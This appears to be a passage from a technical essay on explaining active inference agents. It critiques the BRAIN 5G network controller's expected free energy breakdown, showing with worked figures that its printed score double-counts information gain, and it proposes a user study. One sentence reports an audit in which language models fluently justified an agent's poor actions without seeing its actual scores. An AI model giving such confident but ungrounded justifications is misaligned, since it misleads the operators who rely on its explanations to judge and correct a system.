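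Studies that only ask people which explanation they prefer can't show which one works. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. But in Anderson and colleagues' study, people who had plenty of information made some of the worst predictions.

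### BRAIN, a network controller with an EFE breakdown

A limited search of preprints found no user study of an expected free energy (EFE) breakdown. The closest papers use active inference for other purposes. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) models the viewer of a visualization as an active inference agent, and *Active Inference with People* uses active inference to run adaptive experiments.

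Basaran, Maier and Dressler (2026), however, present the EFE terms of a working system as explanations. Their agent, described in *BRAIN*, controls a private 5G network on a testbed. Three services, called slices, share one radio cell: high-speed data, low-latency traffic and messages from many small devices. Every few tens of milliseconds, the agent decides how to divide the cell's capacity and which scheduling rule to use for each slice. It infers hidden conditions, such as demand, from measurements of throughput, queue length and delivered data.

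Basaran and colleagues write that active inference's built-in explainability "has yet to be concretely validated", and present BRAIN as an intrinsically explainable agent whose EFE breakdown justifies each action. Their evidence is two sets of plots, one showing the agent's beliefs about demand in each slice and the other showing the information and preference terms of the chosen action over time. For high-speed data, the information term is larger at first and the preference term is larger later, which they read as a shift from exploration to exploitation.

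The plots leave out the rejected actions, so they can't support that reading. When an agent is very uncertain, every action may offer a lot of information, so the information term could be large without affecting the choice. BRAIN's printed algorithm already calculates both terms for every candidate action, so the researchers could plot the difference between the chosen action and the runner-up with little extra work.

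An engineer could also easily test whether the information term affected the agent's choices by repeating each logged decision without it and counting how many choices change. Basaran and colleagues describe a sensitivity analysis that varies the balance between preferences and exploration, which would partly answer this question, but they report no results from it in their evaluation. They also didn't test the explanations on network operators.

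The researchers also didn't compare BRAIN's explanations with reward decomposition, although their baseline agents were well suited to it. The reward for those agents is a weighted sum of three components: throughput for high-speed data, queue length for low-latency traffic and delivered data for small devices. A DQN trained with one output per component, all evaluated at the action with the highest total, could have shown an operator how much each service gained or lost from a decision. BRAIN's second set of plots also has a panel for each slice, but the algorithm gives each action a single score, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers divided that score among the slices.

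### What BRAIN's printed score measures

The published algorithm scores an action by its risk minus its information gain. This takes one term from each of the two usual splits of G. To see how the result differs from standard G, let H be the entropy of the predicted observations, −E[ln Q(o)], and let I be the information gain. Then

risk = E[ln Q(o) − ln C(o)] = −H − E[ln C(o)]

standard G = −I − E[ln C(o)]

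printed score = risk − I = −I − E[ln C(o)] − H = standard G − H.

Lower scores are better, so the extra −H term favors actions with unpredictable observations. Because H equals information gain plus ambiguity, the printed score counts information gain twice and also rewards noise. Suppose an agent likes two readings equally and learns nothing from either. Standard G is 0.693 both for an action that always gives the same reading and for one that gives either at random. The printed score is 0.693 for the first action and 0 for the second, so an agent using it would choose the action with the random reading.

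In the earlier coin example, with equal preferences for heads and tails, flipping the coin beats placing it by 0.693 nats with standard G but by 1.386 with the printed algorithm, which counts the advantage twice. A breakdown would list 0.693 less risk and 0.693 more information as two reasons to flip, though both describe the same advantage.

Another equation in the paper adds information gain to the score instead of subtracting it. An agent that minimized this version would avoid learning and place the coin:

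| Score (lower is better) | Flip | Place | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard G | 0 | 0.693 | flip, by 0.693 |
| Printed algorithm | −0.693 | 0.693 | flip, by 1.386 |
| Printed equation | 1.386 | 0.693 | place, by 0.693 |

The equation's sign is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text says that high information gain lowers G. The deployed code may also differ from the printed algorithm. An operator would need to check the code before relying on the plots, because two scores can have the same two labels but lead the agent to choose different actions.

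Even with a correct formula, a breakdown of expected free energy (EFE) may mislead when neural networks estimate its terms. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) finds that the epistemic term can encourage or discourage exploration, depending on how the distributions in it are defined. One trained agent that minimized EFE chose "down" almost every time. A chart of its decisions could show a large "information" bar even though the agent was hardly exploring.

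Wording the explanation fluently doesn't solve this either. In a small audit, *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) found that three language models fluently justified an active inference agent's poor actions in 80–95% of cases without seeing its expected free energy.

### A direct comparison

The missing experiment would give both kinds of agent the same task and ask participants questions with checkable answers. The task could be the rover's choice between the bridge and the detour. The reinforcement learning rover prefers the bridge by 1 (fuel +3, crashes −1, treasure −1), and the one-step EFE rover prefers it by 0.281 nats (information +0.325, fuel +0.405, result −0.450).

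Participants would see one agent's choice with an explanation of why it took the bridge rather than the detour. They would then predict what the same agent would do after a change:

| Change | Reinforcement learning agent | EFE agent |
|---|---|---|
| none | bridge | bridge |
| both routes use 1 unit of fuel | detour | detour |
| the bridge has no hidden condition and fails at random one time in ten | bridge | detour |

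The last change keeps the expected rewards the same but removes the information gain that tipped the EFE agent's choice towards the bridge. A participant who understands each agent's reasons should therefore give different answers for the two agents. The researchers can find the correct answers by running the agents, provided they have trained the reinforcement learning agent on many kinds of river so that it can respond to each change without retraining.

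*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used a similar method for "why not" questions. Participants saw a map with a failed task and an explanation of which conditions had not been met, then a second map that tested whether the explanation helped them predict behaviour. Testing on a new map also prevents participants from copying the answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a test of next-action prediction can't use an explanation that names the action.

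For each agent, one group should see no explanation, another the terms for the bridge alone, and a third the differences between the bridge and the detour. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether contrast helps, which existing studies of reward bars don't establish. Another group should see the EFE contrast with only two terms, +0.325 for information and −0.045 for preferences. These participants couldn't work out what happens when both routes use the same fuel, because the preference term doesn't show the fuel advantage separately.

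The researchers should also show some participants inaccurate bars, such as those from an HRA agent. If people rated these as highly as accurate ones but made worse predictions with them, satisfaction would be a poor measure of explanation quality. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a randomized trial with 70 participants, set out separate hypotheses for accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort, and this experiment should do the same.

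The two rovers differ in both how they choose and how researchers explain them, so either could cause a difference in scores. Researchers could separate these causes by using a single agent that plans over its beliefs and receives a reward for information. Its score can equal an EFE agent's up to a constant factor, so researchers could label the parts of that score as rewards for one group and as information gain and pragmatic value for another. Any difference in the groups' predictions would then come from the presentation.

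Reliably detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% correct would take larger groups than most of these studies had. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 385 independent answers. Several answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so 39 people answering ten questions each would not be enough.
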